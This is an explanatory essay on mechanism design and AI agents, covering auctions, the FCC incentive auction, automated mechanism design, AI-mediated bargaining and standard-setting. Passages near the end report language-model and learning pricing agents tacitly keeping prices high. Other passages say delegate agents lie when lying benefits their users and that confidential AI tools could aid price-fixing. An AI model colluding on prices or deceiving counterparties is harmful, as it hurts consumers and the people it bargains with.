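If headquarters lowers a café manager's sales target each time she reports roadworks, she has a reason to report roadworks that don't exist. Better communication doesn't help, because it carries false reports as easily as true ones. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules that lead to a good outcome even when participants report whatever suits them.

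### Paying for the harm to others

Payments can make honesty worthwhile. Suppose an airport auctions a landing slot and a take-off slot. Airline A needs both and values the pair at $10 million. Airline B wants only the landing slot, which it values at $6 million, and airline C wants only the take-off slot, which it values at $7 million. Giving the slots to B and C produces the highest total value, $13 million. But if winners pay what they bid, B has a reason to bid less than $6 million.

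The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. It then charges each winner the loss its presence causes the others.

| Winner | Best total for the others without it | What the others get with it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | $10 million (A takes both slots) | $7 million | $3 million |
| C | $10 million (A takes both slots) | $6 million | $4 million |

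B's report affects whether it wins, but not how much it pays if it wins. If B reports $4 million, it still wins and pays $3 million. If it reports $2 million, A wins, and B misses a slot worth $6 million to it that it could have had for $3 million. If the slot were worth only $2 million to B, reporting $6 million would make it pay $3 million, more than the slot is worth to it. Honesty is therefore best whatever the others report, and economists call such a mechanism strategy-proof.

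Under VCG, no airline can gain by lying alone, but a group can gain by lying together. If B and C each claim $10 million, neither appears to impose a loss on the other airlines, whose best total is $10 million whether or not it takes part. B and C therefore pay nothing for their slots.

### Why it is enough to study honest reports

Suppose two people bid for a painting, and the higher bidder wins and pays her own bid. If each person's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which each bids half her value. Now suppose each person instead reports her value to a program, which bids half of it for her. Someone with a value of 0.8 could report 0.6, and the program would bid 0.3. But she could have bid 0.3 in the original auction, and 0.4 was better for her, so she has no reason to lie to the program.

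The same construction works for any mechanism. According to the revelation principle, if participants reach an outcome in an equilibrium of one mechanism, another mechanism can produce the same outcome by asking them for their private information, and answering honestly is an equilibrium. So to prove that no mechanism can achieve a goal, a theorist only has to rule out those in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

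The bidding program closely resembles an AI delegate, an agent that learns what its user wants and acts for her. Delegates alone therefore can't achieve outcomes that no earlier mechanism could, although they may make the possible ones easier to reach. The principle also assumes that sending long reports takes no effort, and that whoever receives them can commit to using them only as promised. For example, if a shop's software learns that you would pay $900, it must be unable to use that information to charge you $899.

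### Voting

Many group decisions don't involve payments. Suppose nine people vote on three options. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, A, C, and two rank them C, B, A. If everyone votes for their favourite, A wins with four votes. The two supporters of C do better by voting for B, which then wins with five.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that honesty can't always be the best strategy for every voter unless one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins. Their theorem covers voting rules that don't involve chance, can choose any of at least three options, and let voters rank the options in any order.

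Voting can be strategy-proof if these assumptions are relaxed. Majority voting is strategy-proof when there are only two options. With more options, a rule can still be strategy-proof if everyone likes an option less the further it is from their ideal. Suppose three colleagues with such preferences want an office at 18, 20 and 25 degrees. If the thermostat is set to the average of their reports, the third can get exactly 25 by claiming to want 37. If it is set to the middle report, 20, the third can't make the office warmer by exaggerating.

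Voting can work worse when the participants are more intelligent. Voters usually need a good guess about how others will vote to gain from lying about their own preferences, and an AI delegate may guess better than its user would.

### One buyer and one seller

Payments do not remove every difficulty. Suppose one person owns an item that costs her $c$ to give up, and another values it at $v$. The two numbers are independent, each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each person knows only their own. They should trade whenever $v$ exceeds $c$. Write $x = v - c$ for the gap. Small gaps are more common than large ones, with density $1-x$, so if every worthwhile trade happened, the average gain per meeting would be

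$$\int_0^1 x(1-x)\,dx=\frac{1}{6}.$$

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can bring about all these trades under four conditions:

- The value and the cost are independent and private, and their possible ranges overlap.
- Each side acts in its own interest.
- Each side can walk away after learning its own number.
- Nobody outside subsidises the trade.

The obstacle is that the mechanism has to leave people enough profit that they don't lie. When it makes a deal with a buyer of value $v$, every buyer with a higher value could pretend to have value $v$. A share $1-v$ of buyers have higher values, so each such deal requires leaving buyers an average profit of $1-v$. A share $c$ of sellers have lower costs, so by the same reasoning sellers must be left $c$. The total is $1-v+c$, or $1-x$, while the deal produces the gap $x$. So without a subsidy, the average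 gap among completed deals has to be at least one half.

If all worthwhile trades went ahead, the average gap would be only one third. The mechanism has to give up the least valuable ones. If it allows only trades with a gap of at least $k$, the average gap is $(1+2k)/3$, which reaches one half when $k$ is one quarter. The best possible rule therefore trades only when the value exceeds the cost by at least a quarter, and the average gain is

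$$\int_{1/4}^1 x(1-x)\,dx=\frac{9}{64},$$

about 84 per cent of 1/6. Seven out of every 16 worthwhile deals fail, but they are the smallest ones.

A simple mechanism reaches this limit. Each side submits one sealed price, and if the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game in which the buyer bids $\tfrac{2}{3}v+\tfrac{1}{12}$ and the seller asks $\tfrac{2}{3}c+\tfrac{1}{4}$, so they trade exactly when $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least a quarter. If the value is 0.6 and the cost 0.4, the buyer bids 0.48 and the seller asks 0.52, and they lose a deal worth 0.2. The game also has worse equilibria.

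A more intelligent mechanism can't beat 84 per cent here, because the theorem covers every set of rules, including any that a superintelligent program might invent. However intelligent the program is, it can't work out $v$ or $c$ if its only evidence comes from people who have a reason to misstate them. AI could still help by changing the conditions the theorem assumes.

### Which assumptions could AI change?

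AI might make less information private. If a program can predict from past records that the buyer's value is above 0.6 and the seller's cost below 0.4, a price of 0.5 suits every possible pair and all the trades happen. But buyers who know that a program studies their purchases may turn down good offers now to look less eager later. Even when they knew everyone's limits, some of Erdogan and colleagues' language-model traders, which used a similar midpoint rule, lost over a third of the gains from trade.

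AI might also make more information verifiable. If an auditing program can check the seller's cost against her invoices, she can't exaggerate it. She could withhold the invoices, but the buyer would then suspect that her costs were low. This doesn't work for information that isn't recorded, such as how much someone loves her home.

Commitment can solve the problem completely. Suppose a trading platform charges each buyer the seller's reported cost and pays each seller the buyer's reported value. This is VCG, so reporting honestly is each side's best strategy and every worthwhile trade happens, but the platform loses $v-c$ on each trade, or 1/6 per meeting on average. A fee of 1/12 per meeting from each side covers that loss on average and leaves each side with an expected gain of 1/12. But people have to agree to the fee before they know their own value or cost. A buyer who already knows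 that her value is 0.1 expects to gain only 0.005 before the fee, so she would refuse.

AI agents that handle thousands of deals for the same user could make such advance agreements more practical. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that linking many similar decisions reduces the loss even if nobody verifies what each side claims. For example, the rules might let a seller's agent claim a cost in the highest tenth of its costs in only one deal out of ten. The loss shrinks towards zero as the number of independent deals grows, provided everyone knows how often high costs really occur.

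Having more participants can help or hurt. In a market for identical goods, Preston McAfee's mechanism is strategy-proof, never runs a deficit and gives up at most the least valuable trade. In Vernon Smith's market, the mechanism would offer everyone $2.00, the average of the limits of the first buyer and seller who shouldn't trade ($1.75 and $2.25), and all the worthwhile trades would happen at that price. But if a project needs everybody's consent, each person can hold out for most of the gains, and adding people makes agreement less likely.

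### The American incentive auction

The United States faced this hold-out problem when it wanted to move frequencies from television to mobile internet. Mobile operators needed the same channels across the country, so hundreds of stations would have had to give up their licences. In *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation*, Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017) use an example of three stations in a line to explain the difficulty. These researchers advised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the regulator that ran the auction, so they were assessing their own work.

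The northern and southern stations use channel 4, and the central one uses channel 3 to avoid interference. Suppose channel 4 is worth 10 to each of two mobile operators. The northern station is worth 3 to its owner, the southern one 4 and the central one 8. VCG would pay the northern station 6 (the operator's 10 minus the southern station's 4) and the southern station 7 (10 minus 3). The two stations would receive 13 in total, but the winning operator would pay only 10.

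In 2012 Congress gave each station a right to broadcast on some channel, though not necessarily its current one. The FCC could now buy out the central station instead, for 8, and move the other two to channel 3. Competition from this option cuts the northern station's VCG payment to 4 and the southern station's to 5, so the operator's 10 covers both. In other cases a deficit would remain.

VCG was still impractical, because it requires the best possible assignment of channels, and then another one for each winner as if that winner had stayed away. Leyton-Brown and colleagues couldn't solve this problem exactly for the whole country even with weeks of computing, and approximate solutions could make some prices wrong by several orders of magnitude. The FCC used a descending-clock auction instead. In simplified form it worked like this:

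1. Offer each station a high price to go off the air. Any station that declines keeps broadcasting.
2. Take the remaining stations in turn, and check whether each would still fit into the available channels with all those that have chosen to keep broadcasting.
3. If it fits, lower its price. The station either accepts the new price for now or leaves the auction for good.
4. If it doesn't fit, freeze its price. The station will sell at that price.
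5. Stop when every station has left or has a frozen price.

Suppose three neighbouring stations are worth $9 million, $6 million and $4 million to their owners, and no two can share a channel. With one channel available, the first station leaves the auction and stays on air when the price drops below $9 million. The other two no longer fit, so the FCC buys both for $9 million each. With two channels available, the second station can also stay on air, and the FCC buys only the third, for $6 million.

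An owner with one station does best by accepting offers above what it is worth to her and refusing those below. Otherwise, she may miss a profit or sell at a loss. She doesn't have to understand how the FCC computes its prices. *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* proves that when each bidder owns one station, these clock auctions also resist manipulation by groups of bidders, unlike VCG.

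### The solver behind the clock

The check in step 2 is NP-hard, like scheduling with three machines. Each check involved about 3,000 American and Canadian stations and millions of constraints of the form "these two stations can't use these two channels at once". The auction had to run tens of thousands of checks one after another, with about a minute for each.

*Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017) describes SATFC, the program that made the checks. The team supplied existing solvers, ideas for speeding them up and many adjustable settings. Another program then searched for combinations of settings that worked well on problems from simulated auctions, and chose eight solvers with complementary strengths to run side by side.

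Looking for a free channel without moving any other station was enough to solve over 97 per cent of the checks in the main television band. Newman and colleagues tested SATFC on 10,000 of the remaining harder cases. It solved 96 per cent within a minute, compared with 80 per cent for the best standard solver. When SATFC ran out of time, the auction assumed the station didn't fit and froze its price. This might cost the government money, but it gave owners no reason to lie.

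The auction ran from March 2016 to April 2017 and cleared 14 channels. Mobile operators paid $19.8 billion. Of that, $10.05 billion went to 175 broadcasters, and more than $7 billion was left for the Treasury after costs. According to TelecomTV's *FCC announces results of world's first broadcast incentive auction*, another 957 stations had to change channels.

Nobody can compare this result with the best possible one for the whole country. In simulations of the area around New York, which were small enough to solve exactly, the stations that went off the air were worth on average 4.8 per cent more than in the best outcome. The payments were 24 per cent lower than under VCG. The simulated owners bid honestly and had one station each.

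### Searching for the rules by program

People chose the incentive auction's rules and used automatic search only for the solver's settings. In 2002 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed having a program search for the rules themselves, an approach they called automated mechanism design. The revelation principle makes the search easier, because the program only has to consider rules that reward honest reports.

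If the buyer and seller each have 100 possible numbers, a mechanism is a table with 10,000 rows, one for each pair of reports, which lists the probability of trade and the payment. Linear programming can fill in the table to maximise the average gain while ensuring that nobody gains by reporting a false number and nobody loses by taking part. With ten participants, the table would have $10^{20}$ rows. Finding the best mechanism also becomes NP-hard if the mechanism can't use chance.

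A neural network can represent an auction's rules without a table listing the outcome for every combination of bids. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced RegretNet, a network that takes in bids and produces an allocation and payments. Its training rewards revenue and penalises regret, the most that a bidder could gain by lying. RegretNet came close to the best auction in cases where economists already knew it, and produced new auctions in cases where they didn't.

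Some later networks use menus. GemNet, which Wang, Jiang and Parkes published in 2024, gives each bidder a list of options with prices that depend only on the other bids, and assigns her the option that is best for her according to her bid, so she can't gain by misreporting her preferences. But the program has to make sure two bidders never receive the same item. The same researchers' BundleFlow (2025) handles very large numbers of possible bundles, but for only one bidder.

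In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Guo and Conitzer asked language models to write mechanisms as computer code. A correction step repairs any mechanism that violates a requirement such as strategy-proofness. A program then scores each mechanism, and the models revise the promising ones. People can read the resulting code more easily than a neural network's weights.

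| Method | What the program searches | Is honesty best? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | Every entry in the table | Yes, for the listed values and probabilities |
| RegretNet | A network's weights | Approximately, as far as tests can find profitable lies |
| Menus | Options and prices | Yes, if the menus never conflict |
| Code from language models | Short programs | Yes, if the correction step works |

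With all four methods, people still decide what outcomes are possible, what to maximise and which values participants are likely to have. If they misjudge those values, a menu may still reward honesty but bring in much less money. The guarantees also assume that participants choose what is best for them. In Chupilkin's 2026 experiment, different language models did best under different market rules, which suggests that designers should test rules on the agents that will use them.

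### Bargaining over everything

Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap enough. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, claims in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could make it very cheap. In one of his examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma sets a price for diesel lorries to enter the street. Each lorry's agent then either pays the residents or reroutes the lorry. In another example, a property developer pays homeowners to accept an ugly building.

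Making bargaining fast and easy doesn't remove private information. The lorry's agent has a reason to understate what the route is worth, and the family's agent has a reason to overstate the harm. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that the two agents would sometimes miss a deal that could have benefited both sides, even if they could negotiate instantly and for free. A building that needs every homeowner's consent has the same hold-out problem as the television channels.

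Krier suggests that homeowners form a bargaining club. Each privately states the least she would accept, and the software makes the developer a single offer. An owner can sometimes gain by exaggerating, although Krier argues that this is pointless because it may prevent the deal and everyone receives the same price anyway. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000, and the developer would pay up to $200,000 in total. A common price that satisfies all three has to be at least $60,000 each. If the third owner claims $66,000, the total is $198,000, the developer still agrees, and she gains $6,000.

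She runs a risk because she doesn't know the developer's limit, but so does the seller who asks too much in the two-person case. The club could remove the temptation by fixing a price that doesn't depend on anyone's report. But at $50,000 each, the third owner would refuse, and a deal worth $110,000 would fail.

Krier's other remedy is to tax owners on the price they state. If the tax is 1 per cent a year, overstating the price by $100,000 costs an owner $1,000 annually. A tax alone would encourage owners to understate the price, so economists who propose such taxes usually also require owners to sell at the price they state. The combination discourages both overstating and understating, but it changes property rights, as Congress did for television stations. An owner who doesn't want to sell her home would have to state a high price and pay tax on it.

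Krier leaves the starting allocation of rights to law and democratic politics. He also wants the state to enforce contracts and prevent catastrophic harm, such as an engineered pandemic. A reader of his essay objected that some friction is useful because it shows how much people care. For example, employers learn less from a tailored job application when a program can produce hundreds of them.

These proposals would need very capable agents, mainly to understand their users. Krier wants an agent to know that someone tolerates loud music on Saturday but not on Sunday, and to apply that kind of knowledge to situations it hasn't seen. That seems to require at least a good general-purpose model. Once the agent has a number to report, a narrow program can collect a toll or compare two prices. Understanding the user better doesn't make the agent more honest, since an agent that serves only its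 user will lie when lying benefits her.

### Trusted intermediaries

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes a neutral program that mediates between the delegates. The program would receive each side's private information, keep it confidential and search for a deal that both would like. This could help with complicated negotiations, such as when a company cares most about a delivery date and its supplier about payment terms, but neither wants to reveal that to the other.

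Forethought, a research organisation, acknowledges that impossibility theorems imply misleading the mediator will sometimes be worthwhile. It proposes aiming for a system where lying is rarely worthwhile, gains little, or is worthwhile only in circumstances that are hard to recognise. This is a reasonable goal for everyday deals, since the loss in the uniform example was only 16 per cent. It is less reassuring when the delegates are good at recognising those circumstances.

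Confidential monitoring by AI could make costs verifiable before a deal and show afterwards whether each side kept its promises. In Forethought's sketch, two organisations agree on questions about one of them. An AI auditor reads that organisation's records, reports the answers and how complete the records seemed, and then deletes its copy. Both sides would have to trust the auditor not to leak anything or favour the other side, and the audited organisation might supply forged records.

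Forethought thinks low-stakes negotiation is possible with current models. It says the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't available yet, and that nobody knows how to make delegates pursue a user's real interests instead of pleasing her in the short term. The most useful kinds of monitoring would need to be very reliable, though much of that reliability is a matter of hardware and security rather than intelligence.

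The same tools could help people collude. Airlines B and C would have paid nothing for their slots if each could have trusted the other to claim $10 million, and a confidential program that monitored their agreement would provide that trust. Forethought lists price-fixing and coup plots among the possible abuses.

### What the incentive auction asked of people and software

The owner of a single television station needed only to know what it was worth and compare that with an offer. The decision was harder for owners who could also move to a less desirable band, or who had several stations. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) shows that an owner with several stations could gain by keeping some out of the auction, which raised the price of the others. In the paper's simulations, this strategy increased payments to stations by 13.5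 to 42.4 per cent, so the auction worked worse when these owners were more skilled.

The mechanism ran on narrow software that answered one question repeatedly. The mechanism could tolerate some failures because, under the rules its designers chose, a missed solution affected only cost and efficiency. In national simulations by Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*, replacing SATFC with the best standard solver raised the average cost by 22 to 45 per cent.

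The designers had no such solver for their hardest choices, and one of those choices turned out badly. The FCC first tried to clear 21 channels. It agreed prices with the stations before finding out what mobile operators would pay, and spent a month lowering the total to $86 billion. The operators then offered about $23 billion. The auction needed three more rounds of buying and selling, each with a smaller target. By the time the FCC reached the right target, stations had already left the auction, which limited how it could fit the other stations into the remaining channels.

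The later study by Leyton-Brown and colleagues proposes selling to the operators first, then stopping the purchases as soon as they cost more than the sale raised. That rule would have ended the first attempt by the end of its first day of bidding, because the frozen prices had passed $50 billion by the end of the opening round. In simulations, the FCC's procedure cost 4 to 50 per cent more than starting with the right target, while the proposed one cost at most about 1 per cent more.

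People thought of this improvement, and a program tested it. A general-purpose model might now suggest similar changes, and a simulator could rank them once someone had specified how to weigh cost against the number of channels cleared. Redefining broadcasters' rights, however, took something away from the stations, so although a program could have proposed it, the change needed an Act of Congress to take effect.

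## Setting standards and settling on conventions

In the incentive auction, companies competed for channels that only one of them could use in any given place. Choosing a technical standard, such as the shape of a charging plug, is a different problem, because everyone can use the same plug and each company gains when others do. Several designs would usually work, but the companies have to end up with the same one, and they often disagree about which.

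### Matching when preferences differ

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes the problem as a game between two firms. Each firm gets $C$ if both adopt the same design. The firm whose design it is also gets a private benefit $D$, perhaps because it already has the factories or the patents. If each sticks to its own design, each gets $B$, which is less than $C$. Suppose $C=2$, $D=1$ and $B=1$. Firm 1's design is plug A, firm 2's is plug B, and both firms get nothing if each adopts the other's plug. Each cell gives firm 1's payoff, then firm 2's.

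| | Firm 2 uses plug A | Firm 2 uses plug B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses plug A** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Firm 1 uses plug B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this pattern the battle of the sexes. It has two equilibria in which neither firm chooses at random, one where both use A and one where both use B. If both use A, firm 2 would prefer that both use B, but switching alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 1.

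There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the firms choose at random. Let $p$ be the probability that each firm uses its own plug. Firm 2 then gets $2p$ on average from plug A and $p+3(1-p)$ from plug B. It is willing to choose at random only if these are equal, which makes $p$ three quarters. The firms match in only three cases out of eight, and each gets 1.5 on average, less than the 2 it would have had by accepting the other's plug. In general,

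$$p=\frac{C+D}{2C+D-B}.$$

With a larger private benefit, each firm insists on its own plug more often. If $D$ rises to 10, each does so 12 times out of 13, and their plugs match about 14 per cent of the time. Talking beforehand helps less than it does for two drivers on a narrow road, because each firm has a reason to announce that it will never give way.

### Focal points and conventions

People can often make matching choices without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked 42 people to pick heads or tails, imagining that they would win a prize if an unseen partner made the same choice, and 36 picked heads. When he asked where and when they would meet someone in New York without a prior arrangement, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling called such choices focal points. The prize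 is the same for matching on heads or tails, but people choose heads because they expect others to think of it first.

Focal points can help people coordinate even when their interests conflict. In another of Schelling's questions, two people each picked heads or tails. If both picked heads, the first person would receive $3 and the second $2, and if both picked tails, the amounts would be reversed. Matching on heads would pay the second person less than matching on tails, yet 15 of the 22 people in that position picked heads, as did 16 of the 22 in the first position.

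Repetition can turn a lucky match into a convention. The philosopher David Lewis gave an example from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, both got an engaged tone, and if both waited, the call stayed cut off. Residents settled on the rule that the original caller rings back. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis defined a convention as a regularity that everyone follows, expects others to follow, and prefers to follow as long as others do, although another regularity would have served as well. He also required common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows these facts, knows that the others know them, and so on.

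In 1993 the economist Peyton Young showed that agents can come to behave as a convention requires without the sophisticated minds that last condition seems to need. In a rough version of his model, called adaptive play, each driver arriving on a road without rules looks at three of the last ten drivers, chosen at random, and keeps to the side that most of those three used. There is always some chance that the next ten drivers will all see a majority for the same side, so sooner or later this happens. If that side is the left, every later sample shows only left, and everyone keeps left from then on. The same applies to the right.

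Young then let drivers make occasional mistakes. Suppose two drivers who both keep left get 3 each, two who both keep right get 2 each, and drivers who choose different sides get nothing. A driver who sees a share $s$ keeping left does better on the left when $3s$ exceeds $2(1-s)$, so $s$ must be above 40 per cent. Mistakes therefore have to fill 40 per cent of a sample to undo the habit of keeping right, but 60 per cent to undo the habit of keeping left. Young proved that if mistakes are rare, drivers spend almost all their time in the convention that is harder to undo, which here is keeping left. In other games that convention may not pay best, and the change from one convention to the other can take impractically long.

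### Language models that settle on a letter

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models settle on conventions in a similar way. Each group had 24 agents, all copies of one model. The program repeatedly picked two agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw a record of its last five encounters. The instructions did not mention a wider group, so the agents had no reason to seek agreement beyond the current pair.

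Every group ended up using a single letter. Three of the four models did so within 15 rounds, and Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, at about the same speed. A much simpler mathematical model produced a similar pattern. Its agents only collect the names they have heard and delete all but one after a successful match, so the language models apparently didn't need their broader abilities to reach agreement here.

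When all 26 letters were available, groups always settled on A, which single agents already preferred, so A was a focal point. The result was less expected when groups could choose only Q or M. Llama 3.1 agents with no history picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By an agent's third encounter, the figure was 56.3 per cent, and M later became the more likely convention.

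The bias came from how the agents responded to mixed experiences. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, returned to M 85 per cent of the time. An agent with the opposite history returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Each mismatch gave M a slight advantage, which further encounters amplified. Testing one agent on its own would not have revealed this bias, which matters to anyone who checks a model before running thousands of copies.

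In a further experiment, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn a settled convention.

| Group | Share needed to overturn a convention |
|---|---|
| People, in a 2018 experiment | About 25% |
| Llama 3, from the weaker letter | 2%, or one agent in 48 |
| Llama 2, at the highest | 67% |
| Llama 3.1, from the weaker letter | None, because the group switched by itself |

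The stronger letter was harder to displace, as Young's theory would suggest, though the agents were not following his rules. The range is so wide that a designer can't assume a convention among agents will be stable, or that a harmful one will be easy to remove. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the experiment did not mix different models in one group. The agents also had no stake in which letter won, so the study resembles drivers choosing a side of the road rather than two firms with rival plugs choosing a standard.

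### When prices settle too high

Competing sellers can also settle into a pattern, and customers would rather they didn't. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $10 a day at a high price and $6 at a competitive one. A station that undercuts the other earns $15 for one day, after which both charge the competitive price for good. If each station counts tomorrow's dollar as worth $\delta$ of today's, keeping the price high is at least as good when

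$$\frac{10}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 15+\frac{6\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which holds if $\delta$ is at least 5/9. Charging the competitive price every day is an equilibrium too, and so are many patterns in between. The stations therefore face a problem of matching, and in this case competition law tries to stop them from talking about it.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that very simple programs can settle on high prices without communicating. In their simulations, two programs chose among 15 prices. Each program kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each price, given the two prices charged in the previous round. After each round, it updated one estimate based on what it had earned. It tried prices at random at first, then did so less and less often. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs typically earned between 70 and 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly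 would make compared with competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both returned to high prices over the next few rounds.

Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and profits and could write notes for later rounds. The instructions asked for long-run profit and did not mention collusion, yet prices rose above the competitive level. The agents' written plans suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Seemingly harmless changes to the instructions' wording affected how far prices rose.

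Whether this is collusion depends on the definition. Many economists define collusion as a scheme in which sellers reward high prices and punish low ones, and the programs of Calvano and colleagues seem to meet that definition. Others reply that such programs may charge high prices because they stop experimenting too early. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices fell close to the competitive level when the programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. Language model agents that are bad at trading may also leave prices above the competitive level, which could look like collusion.

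American and European competition law mainly forbids agreements between companies, and two programs merely tracking each other's prices may not count as an agreement. Some lawyers want to extend the law to cover this case, while others worry about punishing a company for reacting sensibly to a rival's price.

Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted the software. The researchers inferred adoption from changes in how the stations set prices, so the finding is suggestive, but it is what one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other.

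### Committees and markets

Firms that want a common standard can talk openly, often in a committee. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares this with leaving the choice to the market.

A simplified version uses the payoffs from the plug game and reduces them by 10 per cent for each round of delay. In the market, each firm either launches its own plug or waits. If only one launches, the other adopts that plug. If both launch in the same round, the two plugs stay incompatible permanently. In the committee, each firm either insists on its plug or gives way. If both insist, they meet again, and if both give way, they toss a coin. The table shows the equilibrium in which both firms use the same strategy.

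| | Average number of rounds | Chance of incompatible plugs | Average value to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 1.2 | 40% | 1.86 |
| Committee | 2.9 | None | 2.09 |

The committee is slower but achieves more, even after accounting for the delay. Farrell and Saloner reached the same conclusion in their own model. They also found that the committee works better still if a member can stop negotiating and go ahead alone. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, has an informal motto in this spirit, "rough consensus and running code".

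Either firm could have had a value of 2 by giving way at the first meeting, so the committee's delays use up most of the gain from winning. Tossing a coin at the start would have given each firm 2.5 on average, but it would pick the better plug only by chance. In Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2011), delay can be useful because it selects for quality, so either the coin toss or the long argument may be better, depending on the circumstances. The paper also finds that a neutral party who knows little about the technology can often improve matters by breaking a deadlock. Such a party doesn't need to be intelligent, but the members have to accept its decision.

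Firms also bypass standards committees when it suits them. The two sides in a fight over 56K modems eventually agreed on a compromise that used parts of both technologies. Sony built a Blu-ray player into its PlayStation to promote the format over its rival, HD-DVD, and film studios helped settle that contest, according to Farrell and Simcoe.

### Delay in internet standards

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) measures how much conflict slows a committee. The IETF began in 1986 with mainly academic and government researchers. As the internet became a business, companies' share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to over 80 per cent by 2001. One group working on instant messaging received proposals from both Microsoft and AOL while the two companies were competing for that market.

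The IETF publishes two kinds of document through the same procedure. Standards specify exactly what developers must do for their products to work together. Other documents describe experiments or give advice without official endorsement, so participants have much less reason to fight over them. Simcoe used these other documents as a comparison group. A difficult subject or a disorganised chair should delay both kinds of document, whereas competition between companies should delay only the standards.

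He examined 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003. The average standard took 774 days, compared with 595 for the other published documents. He measured commercial interest by the share of organisations on each group's mailing list with commercial internet addresses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Each additional percentage point added 7.8 days more to a standard than to the other documents. The 30-point rise during the 1990s therefore accounts for about eight months of extra delay.

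Authors could move a contested proposal out of the standards track, which might have distorted the comparison, so Simcoe estimated their original intent from the number of words such as "must" and "shall" in the first draft. The study is still observational, and standards that take longer may be better. But the extra delay is hard to attribute to slow writing or poor understanding, because the same groups were producing other documents under the same procedure.

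In Simcoe's model, committee members delay too long only if they disagree about which proposal should win and a concession takes more from one side than it gives the other. If the loss equals the gain, they stop arguing at the right time. Standards proposed by academics and non-profit organisations took three to six months longer, perhaps because these groups were less able or willing to make concessions.

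### The parts of a committee's work

An AI system that wrote drafts instantly would shorten the 595 days, but it might not reduce the extra delay from conflict at all. Simcoe later noted in *Governing the Anti-commons* (2013) that economists have modelled standards bodies as certifiers, bargaining forums, licensing arrangements and joint research projects. What AI can contribute depends on the part of the work.

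In standard-setting, programs are most advanced at working with the text. In 2021 Jane Yen and colleagues described SAGE, a system that turns an internet standard into working code. It found five ambiguities and six omissions in the document that defines error messages between networks. Once people had corrected these, its code worked with existing Linux software. SAGE used older language-processing methods. General-purpose models can now draft and revise whole documents, but someone still has to decide what the standard should achieve.

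Programs are also well suited to testing whether products follow a standard, because a test usually gives a clear answer. Ruijie Meng and colleagues (2024) used a language model to supply the message formats for a program that sends servers large numbers of unusual messages. The program found nine previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. Finding such flaws doesn't fully test compatibility, but both tasks depend on turning a long document into thousands of specific checks.

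Some evidence suggests that language models can find compromises. In a 2024 experiment by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions. A model drafted statements that the group might endorse and revised them in response to criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. They lost nothing by endorsing a statement, however, whereas a firm that accepts a rival's design may have to rebuild its products. A model might still help by finding cheaper concessions, such as an optional feature that lets the losing firm keep part of its design.

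A committee first needs to know which patents a standard would use. Researchers have used software to compare the wording of patents and standards and estimate how many of the patents that companies declare essential really are. These estimates are more useful for a company's whole collection than for a single patent. Many standards bodies require members to license essential patents on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, which leaves the price to later negotiation. Each side in that negotiation knows things that the other can't observe, so the limits on bargaining with private information apply here too.

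Finally, people have to accept the result. At the IETF, the chair of each group judges whether it has reached "rough consensus" instead of counting votes, which participants could manipulate, and an outside board reviews that judgement. A language model could summarise thousands of emails for the chair. But most standards bodies can't force anybody to use what they publish, so the committee's acceptance is only a signal. Farrell and Simcoe explain that an endorsement works by changing what people expect others to adopt. A model can forecast adoption, but companies still have to commit their own products to the standard.

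### Translating instead of agreeing

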